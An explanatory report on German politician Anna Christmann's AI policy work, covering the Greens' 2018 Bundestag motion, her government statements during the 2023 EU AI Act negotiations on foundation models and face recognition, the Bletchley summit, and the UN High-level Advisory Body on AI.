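# Anna Christmann on AI policy and the EU AI Act

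## Her offices, the AI Act in brief, and the Greens' AI motion of 2018

Anna Christmann (born 1983 in Hannover) is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. She sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025, and was the Economy Ministry's Commissioner for the Digital Economy and Start-ups from 2022 to 2025. That office brought her into the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, because her ministry shared the lead on Germany's position. Her work on AI policy began in opposition, with a motion the Greens put to the Bundestag in November 2018.

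### Career and offices

Christmann is a political scientist by training. She studied in Heidelberg, took her doctorate in Bern in 2011 and then did research in Zurich. From 2013 to 2017 she worked in the science ministry of Baden-Württemberg, and research funding remained one of her main aims in AI policy. *Bewerbung*, her short CV for a Green party conference, lists the posts that followed: the Bundestag's education and research committee from 2017, its digital committee until 2021, and the study commission on AI from 2018 to 2020. She was also her parliamentary group's spokesperson on technology and innovation. Alongside the commissioner's post she coordinated the government's aerospace policy, and in 2023 and 2024 she served on a United Nations advisory body on AI.

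A ministry's commissioner ranks below the minister and has no vote in cabinet. Under the German constitution, each minister runs a department on their own responsibility, and the cabinet settles disputes between ministers. Christmann could argue for a policy inside the ministry, meet companies and explain the government's position in public, but she could not decide that position herself. Her minister was Robert Habeck, also a Green.

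Christmann's work for the ministry overlapped with her work for the Greens in the Bundestag. In November 2023 she answered the digital committee's questions on behalf of the ministry, while the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists her as a substitute member of that same committee for the Greens. In May 2024 she was still her group's rapporteur on an AI motion, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024). Her answers as commissioner are evidence of what the government had agreed, but her speeches from the opposition years are better evidence of what she and her party wanted.

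### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021. The Act attaches duties to the use of an AI system and makes them heavier as the risk of that use rises. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that unjustifiably disadvantage them. High-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, may go on the market only if their providers manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The use of chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new duties.

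A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because companies can build it into many applications, so it has no single use to classify. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, but lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

Parliament and the Council of member states each agreed on a version of the text, then negotiated a final one with the Commission in closed talks called a trilogue. They reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved the text in March 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025.

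Germany took part through the Council, and the Economy and Justice Ministries jointly led for the government. The Free Democrats (FDP), the most market-liberal party in the coalition, ran the Justice Ministry. A German position in 2023 was therefore already a compromise between at least two ministries and two parties when Christmann presented it.

### What the Greens asked for in 2018

Five years earlier, the Greens were in opposition to a coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD). The government had published only an outline of its AI strategy when Christmann, Janecek and colleagues (2018) set out their alternative in the motion *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The motion's full title translates as "Artificial intelligence: develop it on the basis of European values and shape it for the good of society and the environment". Christmann is listed first among 23 members,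 followed by the whole parliamentary group. She was the motion's leading sponsor, but it is a party document, so individual demands cannot be attributed to her personally.

In their 2018 motion, the Greens feared that Germany was falling behind on AI. China, France, Canada and the United States had all produced AI strategies within eighteen months, some backed by billions, while Germany had only vague announcements and no budget. The Greens argued that only a country that understands AI and invests in technological leadership can shape it by its own legal and ethical standards and avoid dependence on American or Chinese suppliers. They saw state surveillance in China and the growing market power of a few digital corporations in the United States as bad models. They wanted Europe to find its own way, and considered a consistent legal framework a precondition for that, not a brake on it.

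Part of this argument is weaker than the Greens made it sound. The EU can impose rules on foreign suppliers who want to sell in Europe, whether or not European firms lead the field, and it later did so with the AI Act. The argument does hold for what gets built, because a regulator can forbid a harmful product but can't order an American company to develop the kinds of application the motion wanted, such as software for electricity grids or early cancer diagnosis. The signatories' call for technological leadership is also in some tension with their promise to avoid a "blind race" with the United States and China.

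The government had set aside €500,000 for a Franco-German research network. In their motion, the Greens called this far too little and asked for €100 million in 2019 alone for independent AI institutes linked across Europe, in line with ELLIS and CLAIRE, two initiatives by European researchers. The institutes were to be non-profit bodies free to pay high salaries and buy computing capacity, modelled on the Vector Institute in Canada and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg. Their sites would be chosen through a competition based on scientific criteria. The Greens also called for a joint European doctoral programme, long-term support for women in computing, tax relief for research by smaller firms and better access to venture capital for AI start-ups.

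In the motion, the Greens said AI could both help and harm the environment. They hoped for gains in farming, traffic and power grids, and proposed a public foundation, INSDA, to fund socially and ecologically useful applications that offer investors too little profit. They also warned that large computing loads could work against Germany's climate targets, and asked for a national strategy on energy-saving computing.

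The motion's demands on rights are the most relevant to the later AI Act. The signatories wanted the law to require traceable decisions and disclosure of the data used when a learning algorithm decides about citizens, above all in access to public benefits, education, health care and credit. They wrote that for less sensitive uses, a check when someone suspects a problem could be enough. They wanted training data to be varied and free of distortion, so that software doesn't repeat existing discrimination against women or people from immigrant families. They also wanted people affected to be able to contest automated decisions in court, and consumer associations to be able to sue. For police use of face recognition and predictive policing, the Greens asked for strict compliance with the case law of the European Court of Justice and the German Constitutional Court, and for narrow legal powers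 where needed, but not for a ban.

The motion called for a dialogue on AI under the United Nations, a global AI summit modelled on the climate conferences, and an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### The debates and the vote

By the time the Bundestag debated the motion on 30 November 2018, the government had adopted a full strategy and promised €3 billion by 2025. Christmann opened the debate with people's worry that a superintelligence might reduce humans to extras in a world ruled by machines, according to the verbatim record, *Plenarprotokoll 19/69* (2018). She answered that parliament should make clear that AI is "no superpower that simply comes over us" and is a technology for concrete problems. She didn't argue whether anyone could build such a system, and the only lethal danger she named was autonomous weapons.

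As one example, she said that machines could already detect cancer better than humans, and René Röspel of the SPD called out that this was untrue. He had a point, because the studies behind such claims in 2018 mostly tested narrow image-reading tasks, not cancer detection in general.

Most of the dispute was about money. Christmann said the government had put its €3 billion "in the shop window" while budgeting only €50 million for 2019. Andreas Steier of the CDU replied that the 2019 budget held €500 million. Two weeks later, in the research committee, the SPD added existing ministry budgets to the new €50 million and gave a total of €142.2 million, according to the committee's report on the motion, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019). The Greens answered that only the €50 million came out of the additional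 €3 billion. Christmann's and the SPD's figures are compatible, since she counted only new money and the SPD included existing budgets. Steier's is hard to reconcile with either, because the itemised total from the SPD, his party's coalition partner, was less than a third of his figure.

The committee voted on 12 December 2018 and recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. CDU/CSU, SPD and the far-right AfD voted against it, the Greens and the Left voted for it, and the FDP abstained. The parties' reasons differed a good deal:

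- The CDU/CSU wanted to build national networks before European or global ones. It also warned that early overregulation would restrict the freedom of science, and pointed to the role the Greens planned for NGOs in checking algorithms for discrimination.
- The SPD considered the motion overtaken by the government's strategy and missed any mention of retraining for workers.
- The FDP agreed with large parts of the text but thought it gave the state too big a role.
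- The AfD called several demands ideological and feared that German know-how would drain away to France and Britain.

The SPD's complaint about retraining was fair, because the motion deals at length with universities and hardly at all with people already in work. The CDU/CSU's warning is less convincing, because the motion's strict duties apply to automated decisions about citizens, which a laboratory doing basic research doesn't make.

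The motion returned to the plenary on 15 February 2019, together with the government's strategy. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019) records Christmann telling the chamber that the government, when the Greens asked, had admitted it was still working out how to distribute even the €50 million. She also accused it of promoting "AI made in Germany" while neglecting ELLIS and CLAIRE. Nadine Schön of the CDU countered that the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence was taking the lead in CLAIRE. Her reply showed that German researchers were involved, but it did not address Christmann's charge about federal support for the networks. Röspel asked whether a country of 80 million should measure itself against China's spending at all, or should first decide what it wanted AI for. The coalition had a secure majority in the plenary too, so after the committee's recommendation the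 motion had no realistic prospect of passing.

### The study commission on AI

Several opponents of the motion had argued that parliament should wait for its study commission, a body of members of parliament and outside experts that worked from 2018 to 2020. The Greens thought the motion and the commission could proceed at the same time. Christmann belonged to the commission throughout. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list from June of that year, shows that she chaired the project group on AI and health and was a full member of the group on work, education and research.

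Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one of the six project groups, so the chair was less of a personal distinction than it may sound. Christmann's fields were health, research and the working world, while Tabea Rößner was the Green member of the group on AI and the state, which dealt with security. For the second of Christmann's groups, the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) put the share of German companies using AI that year at only 6 percent, which fits her later emphasis on getting the technology into use. When the commission presented its results on 28 September 2020, she gave the summing-up for the Greens. Neumann (2020) photographed the occasion for the Bundestag.

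### What reached the AI Act

Some of the 2018 demands have close counterparts in the AI Act. The motion distinguished sensitive decisions, which need strict rules, from the rest, which may need checking only when there is suspicion. This is a rough version of the Act's risk classes. The motion's sensitive fields also largely match the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems that decide on public benefits, health services, school admissions and credit. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation, and consumer associations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. The Act also bans social scoring, for which the Greens had wanted international rules.

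The overlap shows that Christmann's party was early to hold ideas that were becoming common in European policy, but it doesn't show that the motion influenced the Act. The Bundestag's majority opposed the motion, the Commission wrote the Act's proposal, and the signatories praised the Commission for presenting an AI concept before Germany did.

Other demands appear in the Act in altered form. The Greens wanted spaces where public authorities could try out AI, and the Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings mainly for companies testing new systems. The Greens also wanted labels for machine-written news and for feeds sorted by an algorithm. The Act covers some machine-written text, but the rules on feeds are in another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption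 but doesn't limit it. It is stricter than the motion on face recognition, because it bans real-time identification by police in public spaces, with some exceptions.

The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts military systems. It also leaves out liability for damage, which the Greens had raised for self-driving cars and automated lending. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but dropped it in 2025. The research money, the foundation and the global summit were outside the scope of a product law.

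The largest difference is that the Act contains a whole chapter on general-purpose models, while the motion has nothing comparable. The motion predates ChatGPT by four years and ties every strict duty to what a system decides and about whom. By the last weeks of the trilogue, Christmann was answering for the government, and the main dispute was whether the developer of a model should also have binding duties before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

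## The AI Act negotiations of autumn 2023: foundation models and face recognition

Negotiators hoped to finish the AI Act in early December 2023. In the last weeks, their hardest subject was foundation models, as general-purpose models such as GPT-4 were then called. The European Parliament had voted in June to put binding duties on the developers of these models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the trilogue then moved towards a graduated scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models, until Germany, France and Italy turned against it. Christmann answered the Bundestag digital committee's questions for the government on 8 and 15 November.

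### Developing a model and applying it

Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked on 15 November how the government wanted to regulate foundation models. According to the Bundestag's minutes, Christmann replied that it wanted to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. She said developers should meet transparency rules and provide some basic information, while the Act's core duties should fall on applications.

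Under the German position, a company that builds software on GPT-4 to sort job applications would have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, because it sells a tool for hiring. OpenAI, which developed GPT-4, would mainly have to describe the model. This fits the logic of the original proposal. The same model can write a birthday poem or help a bank refuse a loan, and the danger to a person's rights depends largely on the use.

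But the company at the end of the chain often can't repair the model. Shrishak (2023), in *Not regulating AI should be out of the question*, gave the example of a health care provider whose chatbot gives patients false information. The provider would carry the legal burden without access to the training data needed to fix the fault. Some dangers also involve no regulated application. Shrishak pointed to a model that the French start-up Mistral had released without safeguards in September and that was found within days to give detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing. Someone who asks a model for such instructions at home isn't operating a high-risk system, so in that case only duties on the developer would help.

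Petra Sitte of the Left had raised this problem a week earlier when she asked at what point legal responsibility for a general-purpose AI passes from its provider to its user, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). Christmann had two minutes at the end of the debate for the open questions and did not address this one, although her distinction depended on the answer.

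The Left wanted to class all foundation models as high-risk, and every other parliamentary group voted against its motion. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU said that the risk could only be judged from how a model was used. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology and predicted that nobody would be able to develop such models in Europe any more. He thanked Christmann for a German position that avoided overregulation.

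The Left's proposal had a practical defect. High-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so the developer of a general-purpose model would have had to assess an almost unlimited list of uses. Funke-Kaiser's prediction is less convincing, because the Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU. A developer who moved to the United States would still have to comply to reach European customers. A better argument against the motion is that compliance costs small developers proportionally more.

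### "Mandatory self-regulation"

Three days after the second session, Germany included its position in a joint negotiating paper with France and Italy, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments argued that the risks lie in the application of AI and not in the technology itself. They rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

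The mandatory part was a model card that each developer would publish, covering matters such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, studies of bias and the results of security tests. A new governance body could help to write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. The governments would consider sanctions only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches.

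Christmann had told the committee that there was agreement that transparency rules were needed, and that Parliament's proposals went in the same direction. This was true of transparency, but Parliament also wanted developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and to examine their training data. She did not mention codes of conduct or the absence of sanctions. The three governments may not have settled these points by then, but her answer still made their differences with Parliament sound smaller than they were.

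Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over foundation models, and the paper did not persuade them. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking for in the law. Meyer (2023) quoted this reply in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The reply is strong because the three governments accepted much of the content and mainly resisted making it legally binding.

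A piece on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, was harsher, calling the plan "regulation-washing" without outside checks or sanctions. That goes a little too far, since the paper allowed for a body to check the cards and for penalties later, though neither was certain.

Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in Christmann's ministry, defended the paper as a balance between opportunities and risks in a field that was still undefined. She had a point, because in 2023 nobody had settled which tests of a foundation model were reliable, and a code is easier to revise than a law. But lawmakers can put a duty into law and leave the method to a code, so uncertainty about methods doesn't justify leaving the duty without a penalty. Leading researchers also disagreed over Parliament's rules. The Innovator described Yann LeCun on one side and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton,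 who had shared the Turing Award with him, on the other.

### The Greens in parliament and the Greens in government

Tabea Rößner, who spoke for the Greens in the committee, also rejected the Left's blanket classification and asked for a more flexible solution. But she backed the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament, which she compared to the Digital Services Act, the EU law that puts its heaviest duties on the largest online platforms. A similar scheme for AI would have imposed binding duties that grew with a model's reach or power.

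The CDU/CSU made a related proposal in its own motion, which would have limited documentation duties for foundation models to very large developers, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). The government, by contrast, joined France and Italy in opposing any "two-tier approach". They argued that customers might trust small European developers less if these had lighter duties than large American ones, as reported in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report.

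Rößner and the government agreed on a risk-based law and on transparency, but they differed on whether stronger models should carry heavier duties. They also differed on copyright, where she again sided with the Greens in the European Parliament. She didn't attack the government in the session, and it explicitly rejected two tiers only ten days later. The disagreement was also within the Green party, to which Habeck, Brantner and Christmann all belonged. Christmann's statements to the committee don't show which version she preferred.

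### The Aleph Alpha dispute

On 15 November, Joana Cotar, a member without a parliamentary group, said that Bengio had accused Germany, France and other states of trying to torpedo the negotiations to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha, a developer of language models based in Heidelberg. She asked whether there was any truth to the accusation.

Christmann answered that Germany was pushing the talks forward and wanted a quick conclusion so that companies had reliable rules. It also wanted the best conditions for developers of AI models in Europe. She said this was the government's position "and no other". She did not name Aleph Alpha or deny that its interests had played a part. She rejected the charge of sabotage but largely confirmed the motive, because Aleph Alpha was the best-known German company that fit her description.

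Bengio wanted binding rules. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, an op-ed for Le Monde, he, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other specialists argued that the AI Act must regulate generative AI explicitly and that giving up an ambitious legal framework would weaken Europe.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) collected the most detailed evidence of Aleph Alpha's influence. By its count, the company met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. The company's lobby papers called for rules on the application of models and not on the models themselves, the distinction Christmann later presented. Aleph Alpha's lobbying operation was small, with spending of €30,001 to €40,000 for 2023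 and about a third of one full-time post, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't establish that the company changed the government's mind. The FDP and the CDU/CSU also wanted to regulate uses rather than technology, and the Commission's first draft had taken that approach. Big industry applied pressure too. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported a letter from the main German and French industry federations opposing two-tier rules.

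Protecting Aleph Alpha is also an odd explanation for the rejection of two tiers. In an interview with Visser (*AI Act*, 2023), Daniel Privitera, head of the AI policy centre KIRA, argued for strict rules only for the strongest models. Such rules would have fallen mainly on American companies, but Aleph Alpha might have expected to grow into the upper tier. The Next Web's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023) noted that news of the company's €460 million funding round broke two days before the first committee session.

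Aleph Alpha most plausibly reinforced a position the coalition already leaned towards. The same ministry was responsible for both promoting AI companies and negotiating the rules they would have to follow, and Christmann's post was on the promoting side. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete with the largest language models and turned to software that helps customers use AI, which was not the outcome that supporters of a national champion had hoped for.

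### Live cameras and stored footage

Germany was closer to the European Parliament's position on face recognition than most governments were. Christmann said on 8 November that EU law must rule out real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, meaning software that recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces, while the camera is recording. She wanted to treat retrospective identification from stored footage separately, because investigators need to evaluate evidence, and said the government was still working out its position. Germany also shared Parliament's aim of banning some systems that sort people by biometric features in a discriminatory or intimidating way.

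A week later she explained the distinction. Real-time identification, she said, amounts to mass surveillance without cause, while for retrospective identification the police need a specific reason, such as a criminal investigation, to analyse particular footage.

Sitte considered this a back door to general surveillance and a breach of the coalition agreement. There is some support for her view in the text of the agreement, in which the three governing parties had agreed in 2021 that EU law should exclude biometric recognition in public spaces, without limiting the exclusion to real-time recognition.

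Anke Domscheit-Berg, also of the Left, challenged the distinction between real-time and retrospective identification. She asked whether, if "real-time" means now, retrospective identification begins half a minute later. Christmann referred to the position already stated, and Malte Büttner of the Justice Ministry answered. He said that identification stops being real-time once the recording is complete, and that a recording isn't complete after each image. He said the substantive difference was between identifying huge numbers of people and looking for a particular person with a concrete question.

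Domscheit-Berg then described a case that meets both tests. In it, cameras record every demonstration and every market square, and the next day a police officer checks the footage against a database of wanted offenders. The search has a cause and uses footage already recorded, but the software still scans the face of everyone who was there. She expected more cameras and more storage, and she expected people to think twice before joining a protest.

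Büttner conceded that the AI Act could not fully prevent this. He said that it does not regulate video surveillance as such, and that the courts would have to deal with attempts to get round the ban. When the SPD's Armand Zorn asked whether retrospective searches would need a judge's order, Christmann replied only that Germany was committed to a clear distinction. Later in the session, Büttner told Domscheit-Berg that German law would require a judge's approval depending on how severe the intrusion was, but that this was not a matter for the AI Act.

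Domscheit-Berg made the stronger argument. To find one face in a crowd, software has to compare it with all the others, so a concrete cause limits the purpose of a search but not the number of people it affects. Christmann's distinction still has some value, because a search of stored footage leaves time for a judge to review the search, and the police can't use it to follow people through a city as they walk. But the distinction protects bystanders only if the law also limits what the police may store and which offences justify a search, and Christmann named no such limits.

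### Copyright, standards and outside checks

Christmann treated copyright as separate from the AI Act and pointed to the 2026 review planned for the EU's copyright directive. She accepted that any solution would need transparency about training data, as far as feasible. Parsa Marvi of the SPD went further and supported Parliament's demand that the Act itself require developers to disclose their use of protected works.

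She also said that some of the points under discussion fit better in technical standards than in the Act. Standards are easier to update and tell engineers more precisely what to do. But private bodies write them, and large companies can spare more staff for that work than consumer groups can. Marvi wanted society to have a larger role in setting standards, arguing that AI has a social as well as a technical dimension.

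Finally, Domscheit-Berg asked whether independent third parties should test high-risk systems for safety before sale. Christmann said that the government still opposed this. The Act's basic principle was that providers check their own systems, and she saw no need for change.

### What the adopted Act contains

The December 2023 deal imposed two tiers of binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The duties are close to the "transparency and basic information" that Christmann had described, but they are set in law rather than in a code of conduct.

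The second tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning models capable of causing large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply regardless of how customers later use the model. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 above the threshold, but models of that size have since become common.

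| Position in autumn 2023 | Result in the Act |
|---|---|
| The Left: all foundation models are high-risk | Not adopted |
| European Parliament: binding duties for developers | Adopted, but the risk duties apply only to the strongest models |
| Rößner: graduated duties, as for online platforms | Largely adopted, with computing power as the main measure |
| Germany, France and Italy: codes of conduct, no tiers, no sanctions at first | Codes help developers show compliance, but tiers and fines are in the law |

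Fines for model providers started in August 2026, a year after the duties. But the Act fixed that date in advance, whereas the three governments would have made sanctions depend on repeated breaches and a further study. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

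On Sitte's question about responsibility, Article 25 makes a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. On copyright, Parliament and the SPD got a disclosure requirement into the Act, but only for a summary. As Christmann had wanted, the Act leaves open whether training on protected works is lawful. Her answer on outside checks is correct for most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, because their providers assess the systems themselves under Article 43. Medical devices and some biometric systems can need an independent examination.

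The ban on real-time identification is weaker than the one Christmann had called for. Article 5 covers only law enforcement, and it allows exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, so Germany could keep a full ban for its own police. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, which covers Domscheit-Berg's half-minute delay, but it doesn't set a limit in minutes.

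Article 26 contains the safeguard for stored footage that Büttner had left to national law. Police searching for a particular suspect need approval from a judge or a comparable authority, at the latest within 48 hours. They do not need approval to make an initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The Act also forbids untargeted searches without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Domscheit-Berg's police officer could therefore still run the search with approval, and the Act does not limit how much footage the authorities keep. These rules are among the high-risk duties, which the EU postponed in July 2026, including for law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They will apply from December 2027. Until then, data protection law and national police law govern searches of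 stored footage.

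## The London AI summit and the UN advisory body

Besides the AI Act, members at the committee session of 15 November 2023 wanted to hear about the results of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted on 1 and 2 November. They called it the London summit, though it took place at Bletchley Park, north-west of the capital. Habeck had represented the Economy Ministry and had stood in for Chancellor Scholz among the leaders on the second day. Daniela Brönstrup, who headed the ministry's department for digital and innovation policy, had gone with him. Christmann had not attended, so her account was second-hand, and she twice passed a question on to Brönstrup.

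According to the Bundestag's minutes, Daniela Kluckert (FDP), parliamentary state secretary at the Digital Ministry, said that Britain had wanted to discuss the most serious risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day, but that the talks had been much broader. She said digital ministers from 28 states had met companies, researchers and civil society groups on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders had met on the second. The EU had negotiated the closing declaration for its members in advance. Britain had also announced an international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, for which Germany nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

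### Distant dangers and present ones

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Parsa Marvi of the SPD asked how the government viewed civil society groups' criticism that the declaration dealt mainly with risks far in the future and neglected existing ones.

Christmann replied that the government had also noticed this focus. She said frontier AI deserved attention because more was still to come, but the effects of current models also needed very close watching, and international talks should cover both. She called this "our assessment", so it is primarily evidence of the government's view. She did not say which dangers she expected from future models or how likely she thought they were.

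The two concerns don't have to compete, because a developer can check a model for discrimination and dangerous abilities in the same round of tests before release. But Christmann's answer fits poorly with Germany's resistance that same month to binding risk duties for the developers of such models.

A government can defend this combination by arguing that it should study a poorly understood risk before it legislates, but then somebody has to study it. Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether Germany planned one. Kluckert, answering for the Digital Ministry, said that the government had no further information about the two institutes and planned nothing of the kind. Christmann added nothing to this answer.

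Germany contributed to the joint scientific assessment that came out of the summit. Bengio's panel published its full report in January 2025, and DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) names Krüger as the German government's representative among 96 experts. Such a report gathers existing research, however, and cannot replace a public body that can examine new models directly.

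### Opportunities and open source

Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP called the declaration a minimal consensus about risks and asked how much the summit had discussed opportunities. Benjamin Brake, a department head at the Digital Ministry, said his ministry had pushed for a session on opportunities, which took place on the second day, and that Germany had stressed health care there. He conceded that the summit had concentrated on risks. Christmann added that Habeck had made the same case among the leaders and had wanted their summary to mention opportunities at the start. She said it was the government's clear position to point to opportunities and to discuss the risks together.

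It isn't obvious that a safety summit needed this. The companies at the table had every commercial reason to advertise what AI can do, while few other meetings brought governments together to discuss its worst risks. A month later, the UN body Christmann had just joined made an argument that supports her line better. It said that too much caution also does harm, for example when it keeps software from schoolchildren who lack good teaching and could learn with it. Christmann gave no such example in the committee.

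Christmann went into more detail on open-source models, which anyone can download, run and alter. She called open source one of the summit's interesting debates and asked whether openness brings opportunities because it makes a model transparent, and whether it brings risks because anyone can tamper with the model. Tabea Rößner of the Greens referred to an open letter that followed the summit and raised the worry that new rules would favour companies with closed models. Christmann answered that the participants had discussed the subject but issued no final statement on it. Brönstrup reported that Habeck himself had raised the subject and described it as a double-edged sword, that the scientists present had disagreed sharply, and that Bengio's panel would examine it further.

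Christmann did not take a side. The difficulty she described is real, because a developer can't recall a model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. But outside researchers can examine an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one, and small companies can build on it without depending on an American supplier, an advantage closely related to her own portfolio.

### The AI Act as a forerunner

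When Mordhorst asked whether the summit was influencing the AI Act negotiations, Christmann said it was rather the other way round. In her view, the Act had shown that these discussions were necessary, other countries were looking to Europe, and Europe had been a pioneer in bringing the debate to the international level.

She was right that the EU was ahead with binding law, but her claim is weaker as an explanation of why the summit happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20 had both adopted AI principles in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. That proposal had no separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which were the summit's main subject. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains the timing better, and also helps explain why the EU was still arguing about such models a year later.

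By then several forums were dealing with AI at once. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens joked that Britain had now opened yet another party, and asked how Bengio's panel would relate to a new UN advisory body. He congratulated Christmann on her appointment to it. She saw the number of forums as a good sign and thought they complemented each other for the moment, but said they would have to produce more concrete results. In her view, the UN's advantage was that nearly all countries take part. It would have to find out whether a permanent worldwide process on AI was possible.

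### The UN advisory body

Secretary-General António Guterres had announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. The UN selected 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations and gave them twelve months to propose how the world should govern AI. The chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika of Google. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists managers from Microsoft and OpenAI, professors from Beijing and Moscow, digital rights campaigners, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. It lists Christmann as Germany's aerospace coordinator, although all members served in a personal capacity.

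The UN AI Advisory Body published its first results, the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, in December 2023. The report set out five principles, among them that AI governance should include all countries, serve the public interest and rest on human rights. It also described tasks for future institutions, starting with a regular scientific assessment of AI like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provides on the climate.

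The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed in September 2024. Its main complaint was about representation. Of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, Germany and six other countries had joined all, while 118 countries had joined none. Participation in the summits also varied: China and Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul. These figures support Christmann's point about the UN's wide membership. The body made seven recommendations:

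- a scientific panel that publishes an annual report on AI, quarterly digests on useful applications, and extra reports when new risks emerge
- a policy dialogue on AI governance twice a year, open to governments and other groups
- an exchange for technical standards, with a register of definitions
- a network of centres that train officials, researchers and founders
- a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and models
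- a framework for sharing training data across borders
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The advisory body's proposed policy dialogue resembles the one in the Greens' 2018 motion. Both the motion and the advisory body took the climate talks as a model. The advisory body compared the link between its proposed panel and dialogue to the link between the IPCC and the UN climate conference. It also urged governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

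The final report left the question of open models about as unresolved as the summit had. Its recommendations favour a future with many small and medium-sized models over one in which a few corporations build ever larger ones. It suggested that later workshops discuss whether the most advanced models should have limits on openness.

### Loss of control in the two reports

The interim report mentioned concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" and a possible existential threat to humanity, and noted that experts disagree about how to assess it. The final report concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. The UN polled 348 experts from 68 countries for it in May 2024. About 78 percent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, and 75 percent about the use of AI by states in armed conflict. Fewer than half were that concerned about unintended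 actions by autonomous systems, the category that included loss of human control. But the poll covered only the following 18 months, so an expert could give a low answer and still consider the danger grave in the longer run.

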